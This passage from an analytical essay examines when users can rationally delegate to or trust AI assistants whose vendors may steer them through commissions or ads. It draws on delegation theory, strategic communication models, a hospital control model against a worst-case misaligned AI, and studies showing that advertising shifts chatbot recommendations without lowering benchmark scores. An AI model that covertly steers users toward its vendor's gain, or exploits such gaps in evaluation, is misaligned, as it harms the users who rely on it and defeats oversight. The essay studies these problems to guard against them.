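Their main negative result concerns a user who is willing to hand over every possible decision. Suppose she learned exactly what the assistant believes and is trying to achieve. Herrmann and colleagues prove that her willingness is rational only if the assistant would share every preference she would then have between two options. She must also broadly accept its view of what is likely. If it considers one event more probable than another, she must consider that event at least as probable as the other.

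The proof starts from a single disagreement. Suppose the traveller learns how much weight the assistant gives to commissions, and sees that for one pair of flights it would choose the more expensive flight and she would choose the cheaper one. We can then construct a decision in which she faces those two flights if the assistant gives commissions that weight, and in which the choice makes no difference otherwise. Delegating that decision can only make her worse off. She therefore doesn't want to delegate *every* decision, however small the disagreement is and however well the assistant does elsewhere.

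The proof assumes that the set of possible decisions is rich enough to include the one it constructs, that the assistant is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that the assistant might pick either of two options when it is indifferent between them. Near-perfect alignment is needed largely because delegation has to be acceptable for every possible decision, so one bad decision rules it out, even if the user will never face that decision. The result is a good reason not to give an assistant unlimited authority, but it is very little help to the traveller deciding whether to let the assistant choose among Friday flights.

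The requirements are much weaker for a limited range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who puts the chance of rain at 50 percent and will be offered a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. Her adviser will put the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks he is far too timid, and that it will certainly rain if he says 60 and certainly won't if he says 40. She should let him decide, whatever x turns out to be. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects him to bet exactly when it is going to rain. If x is lower he always bets, and if it is higher he never does, which is what she would have done anyway. They can still disagree, because if the bet costs 0.9 and he says 60, he will refuse it, while she would want to accept if she knew his answer. But without his answer she would refuse it too, so letting him decide is no worse than relying on her own uninformed judgement.

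The adviser in that example shares her values, so the disagreement is only about probabilities. To deal with different values as well, Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected cost of each party's mistakes over the decisions that the user is likely to face. They treat each decision as a gamble that one can accept or refuse. The expected loss from a way of deciding, D, is

L(D) = Σ_ω π(ω) ∫ |g_ω| dμ(g)

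Here π(ω) is the probability the user assigns to state of the world ω, g_ω is what gamble g pays her in that state, and μ describes how likely she is to face each gamble. The integral covers only the gambles that D gets wrong in state ω, by accepting a losing one or refusing a winning one. If she and the assistant would face the same gambles, she should delegate when its expected loss is no greater than hers.

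The traveller's calculation has the same structure. Her expected loss is 0.24 + 0.06k if she decides and 0.08 + 0.11k if the assistant does, with each mistake weighted by how often it occurs and how much harm it does. The assistant's motives matter only through the mistakes they cause. Delegation can therefore be rational even with a badly misaligned assistant if conflicts are rare or minor, while frequent and serious conflicts can make it irrational to delegate to a slightly misaligned one.

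### What reach adds

An assistant may also face different decisions from the ones the user would face alone. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, and each can choose whether to open a box with an unknown payoff. Each box's possible payoffs are equally likely. Alice has access to three boxes, which pay −6, 3 or 9; −8, −4 or 12; and −10, 2 or 3. Bob has access to the same three and two more, one paying 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the other always paying 5. Both open a box unless its average payoff is negative. If each is equally likely to face any of the boxes they have access to, Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. Bob is no better at deciding than Alice, but she should let him play for her, and she would gain even if he charged her 1 per box.

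Herrmann and colleagues treat such a fee as a form of misalignment, since Bob wants it and Alice would rather not pay. The misalignment is mild because Bob earns the same whichever boxes he opens, so the fee gives him no reason to choose badly. A commission on certain flights, by contrast, rewards the vendor for one answer over another. Alice's position is therefore like that of a traveller whose assistant charges a subscription rather than earning commissions.

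Reach can nevertheless outweigh even a commission. Suppose the cheapest flight the traveller can find herself costs 140 euros, but the assistant has access to unpublished fares. If it steers her to one for 120 euros that pays a commission, and leaves out one for 100 that doesn't, she still saves 20 euros. In the extreme case, Herrmann and colleagues argue, even an agent that tries to give the user as little as possible is worth using if its worst option is better than the user's best. Reach can also do harm. For example, an assistant that can sign the traveller up for non-refundable packages exposes her to losses she would not have risked by searching for flights herself.

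The model assumes both parties are Bayesian, meaning they revise their probabilities consistently on new evidence and choose whatever maximises expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice, particularly of neural networks, whose choices may depend on context. They argue that the results are still informative, because if full delegation to a transparent, rational agent requires near-perfect alignment, full delegation to an opaque one should require at least as much.

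That defence is reasonable for the negative result but weaker for the positive one, because the case for limited delegation depends on predicting how the assistant will behave over a range of decisions. The shopping models that Allouah and colleagues tested changed their purchases when products moved around the page, so a loss estimated on one layout might not hold on another.

The user also has to know how likely she is to face each kind of decision. The vendor partly controls this, because it chooses which airlines to sign, and it can sign them after she starts relying on the assistant.

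Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user could also learn by trial and error, sometimes delegating and sometimes deciding alone, and gradually favouring whichever works better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the right policy. The traveller could alternate between the assistant and her own searches and compare what she pays on average, without needing to know which fares the assistant had left out. But fares vary so much between routes and dates that she might need many bookings to notice a difference of a few euros. Herrmann and colleagues also say that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Someone choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment can't repeat the choice often enough to learn this way.

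### Should an authority's view replace your own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to the traveller's own reasons if she defers to the assistant rather than just relying on it. Linda Zagzebski defends *preemption*. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2016) describes this as the view that when you learn that an authority believes something, you should believe it too, and the authority's belief should replace all your earlier reasons. On the rival *total evidence* view, the authority's opinion is one reason among others, though perhaps a very strong one.

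The two views often lead to the same action. Suppose an assistant with no stake recommends one flight and the traveller had picked the other. If their errors are independent, the chance that the assistant is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79 percent

If they had picked the same flight, the chance would be about 95 percent. Someone who weighs all her evidence will therefore be more confident when she and the assistant agree than when they differ, while someone who lets the assistant's view replace her own will be 90 percent confident either way. Both will book the flight that the assistant recommends. The two would act differently if they had unusually good evidence of their own, or if they also faced a decision that depended on how confident they were, such as whether to pay extra for a refundable ticket.

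In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrow form of preemption adapted from Constantin and Grundmann. It applies only to laypeople facing clear experts. The layperson sets aside only evidence from the expert's own field, and only if she has no reason to think the expert has ignored it. Hexsel's main argument is that if she gives her own evidence any weight, her level of confidence will differ from the expert's. Since she has reason to think the expert's is more accurate, she would be choosing the less accurate of the two.

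Alice's rain forecasts show a gap in this argument. You expect her 75 percent to be more accurate than your initial 40 percent, but after hearing it you move to 70, which you expect to be more accurate still. So the argument rules out staying at 40, but it supports moving all the way to 75 only if you have no independent information about when Alice goes wrong. Hexsel could reply that a true layperson never has such information about an expert. That is plausible for a patient reading her own scan, but less so for a traveller who knows that a vendor earns commissions.

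Defenders of preemption have a better reply to people who want exceptions. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggests following the expert except when you know, or are sure, that she is wrong. Hexsel answers that laypeople can seldom know this, and that feeling sure is a poor substitute for knowing, because people are often most certain about subjects they don't understand. If the traveller overruled an assistant with no stake whenever she felt sure it was wrong, she would probably do worse.

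### When motives are in doubt

Lackey (2021) raises a harder problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. According to Hexsel, one of her cases is an American gynaecologist who used his medical authority to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that his conduct is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to ignore her own grounds for suspicion, because whether a procedure is standard is a medical question.

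Hexsel replies that preemption concerns what an authority believes, not what he says. The doctor does not believe that the procedure is standard, so his words give the patient no reason to set her evidence aside. McMyler similarly observes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski's first defence of epistemic authority is about trusting how someone forms beliefs, not what they tell you. Hexsel adds that the patient can reason, without any medical knowledge, that the doctor's assurance proves nothing because he would give it whether or not he was assaulting her.

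The reply works, but it gives preemption a much smaller role. Before the patient can let the doctor's opinion replace her reasons, she has to decide whether he is telling her what he really thinks, and she can decide that only by weighing the evidence about him, as the total evidence view recommends.

The reply is also harder to apply to AI. Lange defines *AI preemptionism* as the view that a system's *output* should replace the user's reasons. A recommendation of the 210-euro flight is an output, whether the assistant compared fares or followed an instruction from its vendor. To exclude this recommendation, a preemptionist would have to say that the assistant is not an authority on flights that pay a commission. Lange's definition of authority, borrowed from Jäger, allows this because it requires an authority to be prepared to help. Under preemptionism, the traveller would then have to defer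 fully to the assistant on bookings without a commission and ignore it on the others.

Ignoring the assistant wastes information when the commission decides only some of its recommendations. Suppose that in half of the 40 bookings where one flight pays a commission, that flight is the better one. With s at 0.5, the assistant recommends the commission flight 95 percent of the time when it is better and 55 percent of the time when it is worse. The recommendation therefore multiplies the odds in that flight's favour by only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. It would carry no information only if s were 1. If the assistant recommends the other flight, the odds in that flight's favour are multiplied by 0.45/0.05, or 9, the same as for an assistant with no stake.

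The traveller should therefore take the assistant's advice when it goes against the vendor's interest, and otherwise use her own judgement. She then finds the better flight in 75 percent of the commission bookings, compared with 70 percent if she always ignores the assistant or always follows it. To do this, she has to know which flight pays the commission, and her estimate of s has to be roughly right.

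Lange prefers a total evidence view for AI because he thinks the usual objections to preemption apply more strongly to machines. Human experts sometimes overlook things a layperson knows, but a system with an impressive record can lead users to assume it has considered everything. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. It may also give no reasons, so a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with its verdict is left with no understanding of the case. The last objection fits an image classifier better than a chat assistant, which gives reasons on request, though these may not be what produced its recommendation.

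His own rule is to defer by default and hold back in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered

A vendor's financial interest is not on this list. It could count as evidence of systematic bias, but Lange asks for signs that the system *is* biased, and a commission shows only that someone would gain if it were. A traveller who has read the vendor's terms and never caught the assistant in a mistake might conclude that she should still defer to it. Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests as well as their track record would help here.

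Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his conditions for deference. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, namely those with a narrow task, rigorous clinical testing and a clinician who can question odd results.

He also argues that people maintain their skills by weighing a system's output against their own reasons, and lose them if they routinely defer. In the worked example, if the traveller stopped comparing fares and her accuracy, q, fell from 70 to 50 percent, the break-even point would rise from 0.22 to 0.44. It would then be rational for her to tolerate twice as much steering, only because she had become worse at managing without the assistant.

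## How much can a user learn from an adviser whose motives are unknown?

To work out whether she would benefit from following the assistant, the traveller needed an estimate of how often it steers. She may not have one. Economists who study strategic communication work out how much a listener can learn, assuming that the adviser chooses its advice to serve its own interest and that the listener allows for this. Their models differ mainly in what the listener knows about the adviser.

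### Vague advice from a biased adviser

In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the listener knows exactly how biased the adviser is. The adviser, who is better informed, sends the listener a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The adviser can lie, and sending a message has no direct effect on either one's payoff.

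Suppose the travel assistant also books hotels and knows which one would suit the traveller best. Hotels lie on a scale, where 0 is the plainest she could want and 1 the most luxurious. Before she asks, she considers every point between 0 and 1 equally likely to be best for her. Her loss is the squared distance between the hotel she books and the best one. The vendor earns more from expensive hotels, so its favourite is always 0.1 further up the scale than hers, and its loss is the squared distance between that favourite and the hotel she books. The traveller knows all this.

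The assistant cannot credibly give exact advice under these conditions. If the user believed its numbers, the vendor would gain by having it report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If she then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the vendor would gain by having it report 0.7. The vendor can adjust to any fixed correction she applies.

Vague advice can still be credible. Suppose the assistant gives only two messages, "modest" when the best hotel for the traveller is below 0.3 and "smart" when it is above. She books the middle of whichever range she hears, 0.15 or 0.65. If her best hotel is at exactly 0.3, the vendor's favourite is at 0.4, which is equally far from both bookings. If her best hotel is below 0.3, the vendor prefers that she book 0.15, and if it is above 0.3, the vendor prefers 0.65. The vendor therefore never gains from a false message, so the traveller has no reason to doubt the message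 she hears.

With a bias of b, an equilibrium with N different messages exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the most she can get. Within a range of width w, her squared error averages w²/12, and the best hotel falls in that range a share w of the time. Her expected loss is therefore

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031

Without advice, her loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so the two messages remove more than half of it. If the bias were 0.05, the adviser could credibly send three different messages, and her loss would fall to about 0.016. If the bias were 0.25 or more, the adviser could not credibly send even two, and she would learn nothing.

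Crawford and Sobel prove that advice takes this form much more generally, with the sender in effect revealing only which range the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, they also show that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences get closer, provided the parties settle on the equilibrium with the most messages. But they might settle on a different one. If the traveller ignores everything the assistant tells her, the vendor has no reason to make the assistant's messages informative, so she is right to ignore them.

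The vagueness also hurts the vendor. Its expected loss is 0.041, but would be 0.01 if the user learned the exact truth and acted on it. The vendor would therefore benefit from a way to prove its assistant's honesty, such as an outside audit.

The model covers one quantity and one conversation, and assumes the traveller cannot check what she hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this model with models of verifiable disclosure, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. A travel assistant falls between the two, because the traveller can check a room rate on the hotel's own site but not the claim that the hotel is the best one for her. If an adviser can only withhold information, she can treat an omission as bad news, provided she knows what the adviser could have told her.

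### When obeying beats discounting

The traveller could instead let the assistant book the hotel. It would always pick one 0.1 above the best one for her, so her loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. That is about a third of what she loses when she takes its advice and decides for herself. Her loss is smaller because the booking uses everything the assistant knows, even though it also reflects the assistant's full bias.

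*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that this holds generally, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the uncertainty of the principal (whoever could delegate the decision). In the hotel example, delegating beats choosing without advice when b² is less than 1/12, that is, when the bias b is below about 0.29. If the bias is between 0.25 and 0.29, she learns nothing from the assistant's advice but still does better by letting it book.

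Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This matters for chat assistants because their users normally make the final choice. If the assistant recommends 0.6 and the traveller knows it has added 0.1, she will want to book 0.5. A vendor that expects this has a reason to inflate the number further, and the messages become vague again. To reduce the loss to 0.01, she has to commit in advance to accepting the recommendation, for example by authorising an AI agent to book without asking her.

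Later work shows that the result does not always hold. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters what the junior reports, and for some biases the minister does better by listening than by delegating. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, where the information is not fixed in advance, communication can lead to the same decisions as delegation.

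The traveller also has to be right about the size of the bias. If she delegates because she thinks the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.4, her loss is 0.16, nearly twice her loss from choosing without advice.

### A policy fixed in advance

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender learns the truth and then decides what to report. A commercial assistant's vendor instead trains and instructs the model beforehand, and the model then applies the same policy in every conversation. If that policy always adds 0.1 and the vendor never changes it, a traveller who knows this can subtract 0.1 and lose no information.

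*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who commits to a policy before learning the facts. The receiver sees the policy and its result in her case, then acts. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge is fully rational and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She also knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but she still convicts 60 percent of them.

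The same numbers work for a shopping assistant. Suppose the travel vendor sells 100 extras, such as lounge passes and insurance policies, and 30 of them are good buys for the traveller. She can't tell which, and she buys something only if she is at least 50 percent confident that it is good. Without advice she buys nothing. An honest assistant would recommend the 30 good products. The vendor instead trains its assistant to recommend all 30 good ones and 3/7 of the 70 bad ones, which is another 30. The probability that a recommended product is good is then

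0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This is just enough for her to buy. (If she hesitated, the vendor could recommend slightly fewer bad products.)

| Policy | Good products bought | Bad products bought | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Follow an honest assistant | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Follow the vendor's assistant | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The user is rational to follow the vendor's assistant, but she ends up no better off than if she never bought anything. The vendor sells 60 products, twice as many as it would with an honest assistant.

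When the assistant advises against a product, it is always right. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that, under the sender's best policy, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is the right one. This agrees with the earlier result that advice against the vendor's interest deserves more weight.

The traveller might try to protect herself by demanding more confidence. Suppose a bad purchase loses her three times what a good one gains her, so she buys only when a recommended product is at least 75 percent likely to be good. The vendor can respond by recommending the 30 good products and only 10 of the bad ones. She buys all 40, and her losses cancel her gains. But the vendor has to know her standard to do this. If it sets one policy for all its customers, those with lower standards than the policy assumes will benefit. A customer who needs only 50 percent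 confidence but gets the policy designed for 75 percent makes the right decision on 90 of the 100 products. The vendor could remove that benefit by personalising its assistant.

A user can also learn less from an adviser whose preferences are closer to her own, which is the opposite of what Crawford and Sobel found. Suppose another customer will buy anything with a 30 percent chance of being good. She buys all 100 products without advice, so the vendor has nothing to gain by telling her which ones are good. She learns less than the cautious traveller, even though her preferences are closer to the vendor's. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this can happen more generally.

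Their model captures how a vendor fixes a policy in advance, but it assumes that the receiver sees the policy, which users of commercial assistants usually can't. If the traveller believes that the assistant recommends 30 of the bad products and it really recommends 50, she will buy 80 products and decide correctly only 50 times out of 100, which is worse than if she never bought. An outside auditor could supply the missing information through regular counts, but each count would be reliable only until the vendor updated the model.

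Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, also model an AI adviser whose developer sets its objectives in training. They assume that these objectives concern only the conversation, such as how helpful an answer seems, and not what the user does afterwards. The adviser then has no reason to persuade the user, so Kamenica and Gentzkow's model would not apply. Even so, a rational user may gain nothing from an adviser that gives only accurate information, because the adviser may earn its reward by dwelling on a product's surprising features. The assumption suits an assistant with no commercial role, but a travel vendor that earns commissions cares what the traveller buys and can train its assistant accordingly.

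### Knowing only the odds of alignment

So far the traveller has known either the size of the bias or the policy. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, suppose that she knows only the probability, α, that her adviser is aligned. An aligned adviser truthfully reports its estimate of how likely something is, while a misaligned one can report anything. Because misalignment could take many forms, in their model she plans for the most harmful one and chooses the rule with the best expected payoff in that case.

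They prove that her best rule always has a *trust region*, a set of reports that she takes at face value. She treats a report outside the region as if it were a suitable one on its edge. When the question has only two possible answers, the region is a range of probabilities around her initial estimate.

Suppose she wants to know whether a strike will ground her flight, and she starts at 50 percent. She chooses what share of the trip's cost to insure, and her loss is the squared gap between that share and the ideal one, which is 1 if the strike happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest estimate from the adviser is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. For this case, Dworczak and Smolin's equations put the top of the trust region at

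u = (1 + α − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / 2α

when α is above one half. The bottom is at 1 − u.

| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the adviser has a 90 percent chance of being aligned and reports that a strike is 97 percent likely, the user should treat the chance as 76 percent. Aligned advisers report more than 76 percent when their estimate is that high, and those estimates average 88 percent. Misaligned advisers do so when they think a strike is unlikely, and their estimates in those cases average 25 percent. About 81 percent of reports above 76 percent come from aligned advisers, so the chance of a strike after such a report is 0.81 × 88 + 0.19 × 25, or about 76 percent.

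The trust region also depends on the decision. If mistakes cost her more when there is a strike, the region shifts towards higher probabilities. She would then insure heavily over most of that range anyway, so a false report there changes her decision less.

When there are only two possible actions and she has no information of her own, the best rule is nearly always to follow every recommendation or none. Let G be her expected gain from buying if she could buy only the good products, and L her expected loss from buying only the bad ones. She should follow the adviser if

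α > max(L, G) / (L + G)

In the shopping example, suppose she gains 1 from a good purchase and loses 1 from a bad one. Then G is 0.3, L is 0.7 and the threshold is 70 percent. The formula never gives a threshold below one half, so an adviser that is more likely than not to be misaligned is no use for a decision like this.

With more possible answers, advice can help even when the adviser is probably misaligned. Suppose four flights are equally likely to be the best, and an adviser that knows which one it is has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. An aligned adviser always names the best flight, so the advice will be right at least 30 percent of the time, even if a misaligned adviser never names it. Guessing would succeed only 25 percent of the time. Dworczak and Smolin show that the minimum probability of alignment at which advice is useful lies between 1/n and 1/2, depending on what the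 adviser knows, where n is the number of possible states of the world.

They suggest applying the rule in radiology. If a model estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, doctors could use moderate estimates as reported, but would treat a nearly certain estimate as strong evidence to be confirmed by further tests or a second reader before they act on it.

The rule is cautious because it assumes that a misaligned adviser tries to do as much harm as possible, whereas most vendors would rather make sales. Suppose a misaligned shopping assistant recommends every product, good or bad. The traveller then loses an average of 0.4 per product by following it, instead of 0.7, and the threshold for following an adviser of uncertain alignment falls from 70 to about 57 percent. She also has to know α and how informative an honest adviser's estimates would be. Dworczak and Smolin take both as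 given, but a user of a commercial assistant would have to find them out.

### Limiting what the system can do

An organisation that deploys an AI system has more options than a single user, because it can control what information the system receives and how many decisions the system makes. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how the organisation should use that control when the system may be aligned or misaligned. Their main example is a hospital that uses AI to help select patients for treatment. Treating a patient has a value of 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated has a value of 0. The hospital knows what share of each group of patients would benefit. The AI can use further information, such as scans and clinical notes, to pick out individuals, but the hospital doesn't know how that information relates to who benefits.

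The hospital has two safeguards. It can fix how many patients in each group receive treatment and let the AI choose only which ones. It can also restrict the AI's inputs so that they don't distinguish too sharply between patients who will benefit and those who won't. Fudenberg and Liang judge each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. In the best case the AI is aligned and its inputs are as useful as the restrictions allow, and in the worst case a misaligned AI uses its inputs to do as much harm as it can.

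In one of their examples, 4/9 of patients benefit, and the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. Among 900 such patients, 400 benefit. If the hospital allows 400 treatments and doesn't restrict the inputs, an aligned AI could pick exactly those 400, for a gain of 400. A misaligned AI could pick 400 who don't benefit, for a loss of 400. The weighted average is a loss of 100, so the hospital would do better to treat no one.

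A smaller quota on its own doesn't help. With 200 treatments, the possible gain and loss both halve, and the average is still negative. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when inputs are unrestricted, every unit of possible gain comes with one unit of possible loss.

The hospital can do better by restricting the AI's inputs. Suppose it gives the AI only information that cannot identify any set of patients in which fewer than a third benefit, and also cuts the quota to 150. That is the largest number of patients the AI could identify as certain to benefit while a third of the other 750 still do. An aligned AI can now produce a gain of 150. If the AI is misaligned, at least 50 of the 150 patients it treats must still benefit, so the loss is at most 50. The weighted average is a gain of 25, the best the hospital can do.

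Under this restriction, the AI may still learn that a patient will certainly benefit, but not that one will certainly be harmed, because a misaligned AI would use that knowledge to choose whom to hurt. If most patients in a group benefit, the hospital would treat by default, so the restriction is reversed and the AI may learn of certain harm but not certain benefit.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that as a hospital becomes more cautious, it should first stop relying on the AI in groups where the right default is clearest. In their example, 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39 benefit, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. As the hospital gives more weight to the worst case, it stops using the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last. When the share who benefit is close to one half, restricting the AI's inputs can do more to limit a misaligned AI.

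An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025), shows why the quota matters. In that version, the AI reports how patients' characteristics relate to benefit, and the hospital treats everyone whose reported chance of benefiting is at least one half. Suppose that, of 100 patients, only the 40 with a certain characteristic would benefit. A misaligned AI can report that none of those 40 would benefit and that two thirds of the other 60 would. The reported total is still 40, so the report is consistent with the hospital's records, and the hospital treats the 60 patients who would not benefit. With a quota of 40, it would have treated at most 40 patients wrongly.

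The 2026 model considers only systems that are completely aligned or completely misaligned, so it does not cover the travel assistant, which usually serves the traveller but sometimes the vendor. It also assumes that the organisation can find inputs with whatever limits it chooses, which would be hard to guarantee for inputs such as free-text notes. In the model, the decision happens only once, so the hospital cannot learn from early results whether to trust the system. Fudenberg and Liang note that in a longer relationship, early delegation would reveal something about alignment but would risk harm.

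The traveller cannot set quotas for her assistant, but she controls some of the information it receives. Telling it when she needs to arrive helps it find a suitable flight. Her maximum price may also help a little, but sharing it shows a vendor that earns commissions how far she can be steered before she looks elsewhere.

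## Why can a high accuracy score miss a divergent objective?

If an AI picks some flights for the commission, those picks lower the 95 percent score its vendor advertises only if the test included questions where it made such picks and the scorers marked them wrong. Defenders of the track-record argument assume both when they say the score already reflects those picks.

### Too few conflict cases

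Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the assistant gets 90 percent right when its vendor has no stake. Only 20 of the questions are conflict cases, and the commission decides half of those. With a, c and s defined as before, the expected score is

a(1 − cs) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.891

Steering therefore lowers the score by 0.9 points. But the score also varies by chance, depending on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is

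√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about 0.95 points. The drop is smaller than that, so someone who saw a score of 89.1 percent couldn't tell this assistant from a loyal one that had been slightly unlucky. For the drop to reach two standard errors, the test would need about 4,400 questions, and the reader would have to know already that a loyal version would score 90.

The traveller's own bookings have a different mix of cases. If 20 percent are conflict cases, as in the worked example, the same assistant gets 81 percent right, eight percentage points below its test score.

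The test results do contain the evidence of steering. A loyal assistant would get about 18 of the 20 conflict cases right, and this one gets about 9. An assistant that was 90 percent accurate on these cases would do that badly by chance less than once in a million tests. Averaging the 20 cases with the other 980 hides the problem, which a scorer would see if she reported them separately.

Many standard tests contain no cases where the AI's objective conflicts with the user's. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works advertisements into its answers. Their system identifies the topic of a conversation, picks one of ten products listed for that topic, and instructs a language model to mention the product where relevant. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on samples from six well-known benchmarks, four times with the advertising system and four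 times without it.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Score without ads | Score with ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 150 | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| MGSM | School maths | 250 | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 250 | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| MATH | Competition maths | 70 | 29.3% | 28.9% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 164 | 30.8% | 28.2% |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 150 | 26.0% | 26.9% |

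The average drop is less than one point. The two largest drops, on MMLU and HumanEval, are between 2 and 3 points, but with so few questions the standard error of a single run is at least 3 points. Averaging four runs reduces this error somewhat.

Even a precise measurement would have revealed little about steering, because no advertiser gains from a wrong answer to a maths problem. The drops, if real, probably occurred because the extra instructions distracted the model. When Tang and colleagues gave the system 1,000 prompts that people had written to ChatGPT, 433 of its answers contained the chosen product. Some of those products may have suited the user, so we can't count all 433 as steering. Still, the result shows that a chatbot can advertise often and keep almost the same benchmark scores.

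The advertising version did score lower in every category of a further test, MT-Bench, in which another model grades the quality of replies in conversation.

Human users were less discerning. Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot, either GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4o, for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. They told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Products came up about eight times per conversation. Between 67 and 88 percent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising.

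Of the six groups, the one that used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated its chatbot the most credible, helpful, convincing and relevant. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for sources. The group that used GPT-4o with labelled ads gave lower ratings, even though about half of the people shown a label overlooked it. When the researchers raised the subject of advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The chatbot also advertised in every reply where the product was remotely relevant, which a commercial service might not do. Still, the result is a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as evidence that an assistant serves their interests.

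### Near-ties

An assistant can also steer users without giving a wrong answer if the scorer accepts several answers as right. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes an experiment on this by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Some prompts contained only the case, and others put a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before it. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, adds that the models in the main experiment had to choose one of four drugs, and that the advertisement described its product without asking the model to recommend it.

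The models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of answers without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports four combinations of model and case in which the share went from 0 to 100 percent. The advertisements mostly changed which of several suitable drugs the model picked. They did not clearly increase recommendations of inferior drugs or of supplements without good evidence.

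A scorer who checks only whether each recommendation follows clinical guidelines would notice little. The model recommends the advertised drug in about 126 more of every thousand answers, but if that drug is acceptable, none of those answers counts as an error, however many questions the scorer asks. Recording *which* drug the model chooses could reveal the effect with a fairly small sample. With 250 independent answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so a shift of 12.6 points would stand out clearly.

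The results also differed widely between vendors, which the average doesn't show. Jeannot reports shifts of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models, between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. In free-text answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9 percent of the time, and their stated confidence didn't change.

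In this experiment, the advertisement was part of the text the models read, but nobody told them to sell anything. Wu and colleagues' flight experiment suggests that the reassuring result about inferior drugs may not hold for an assistant whose vendor has instructed it to favour a product.

Steering can matter even in near-ties. Two drugs can both satisfy a guideline but differ in price, side effects or how often the patient has to take them. The two Friday flights, 70 euros apart, could tie in the same way. If two drugs are equally good for a patient, she loses nothing when an advertiser's payment decides between them, but that isn't a conflict case.

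*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports findings from Nature Health that five AI models strongly favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices substantially increased spending on medicines. An accuracy test that checked only the active ingredient would have counted both products as correct. Wanjek connects the preference with brand recognition and online visibility, so it may be a systematic error rather than the result of paid sponsorship, but the patient or her insurer would still pay the higher price.

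### A target that differs from the user's goal

Scorers can also measure the wrong thing very accurately. In a well-known example, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex medical needs. The algorithm ranked patients by the likely cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these rankings with the patients' actual health.

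The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system spent less on them than on white patients with similar needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would increase Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent of those who got extra help.

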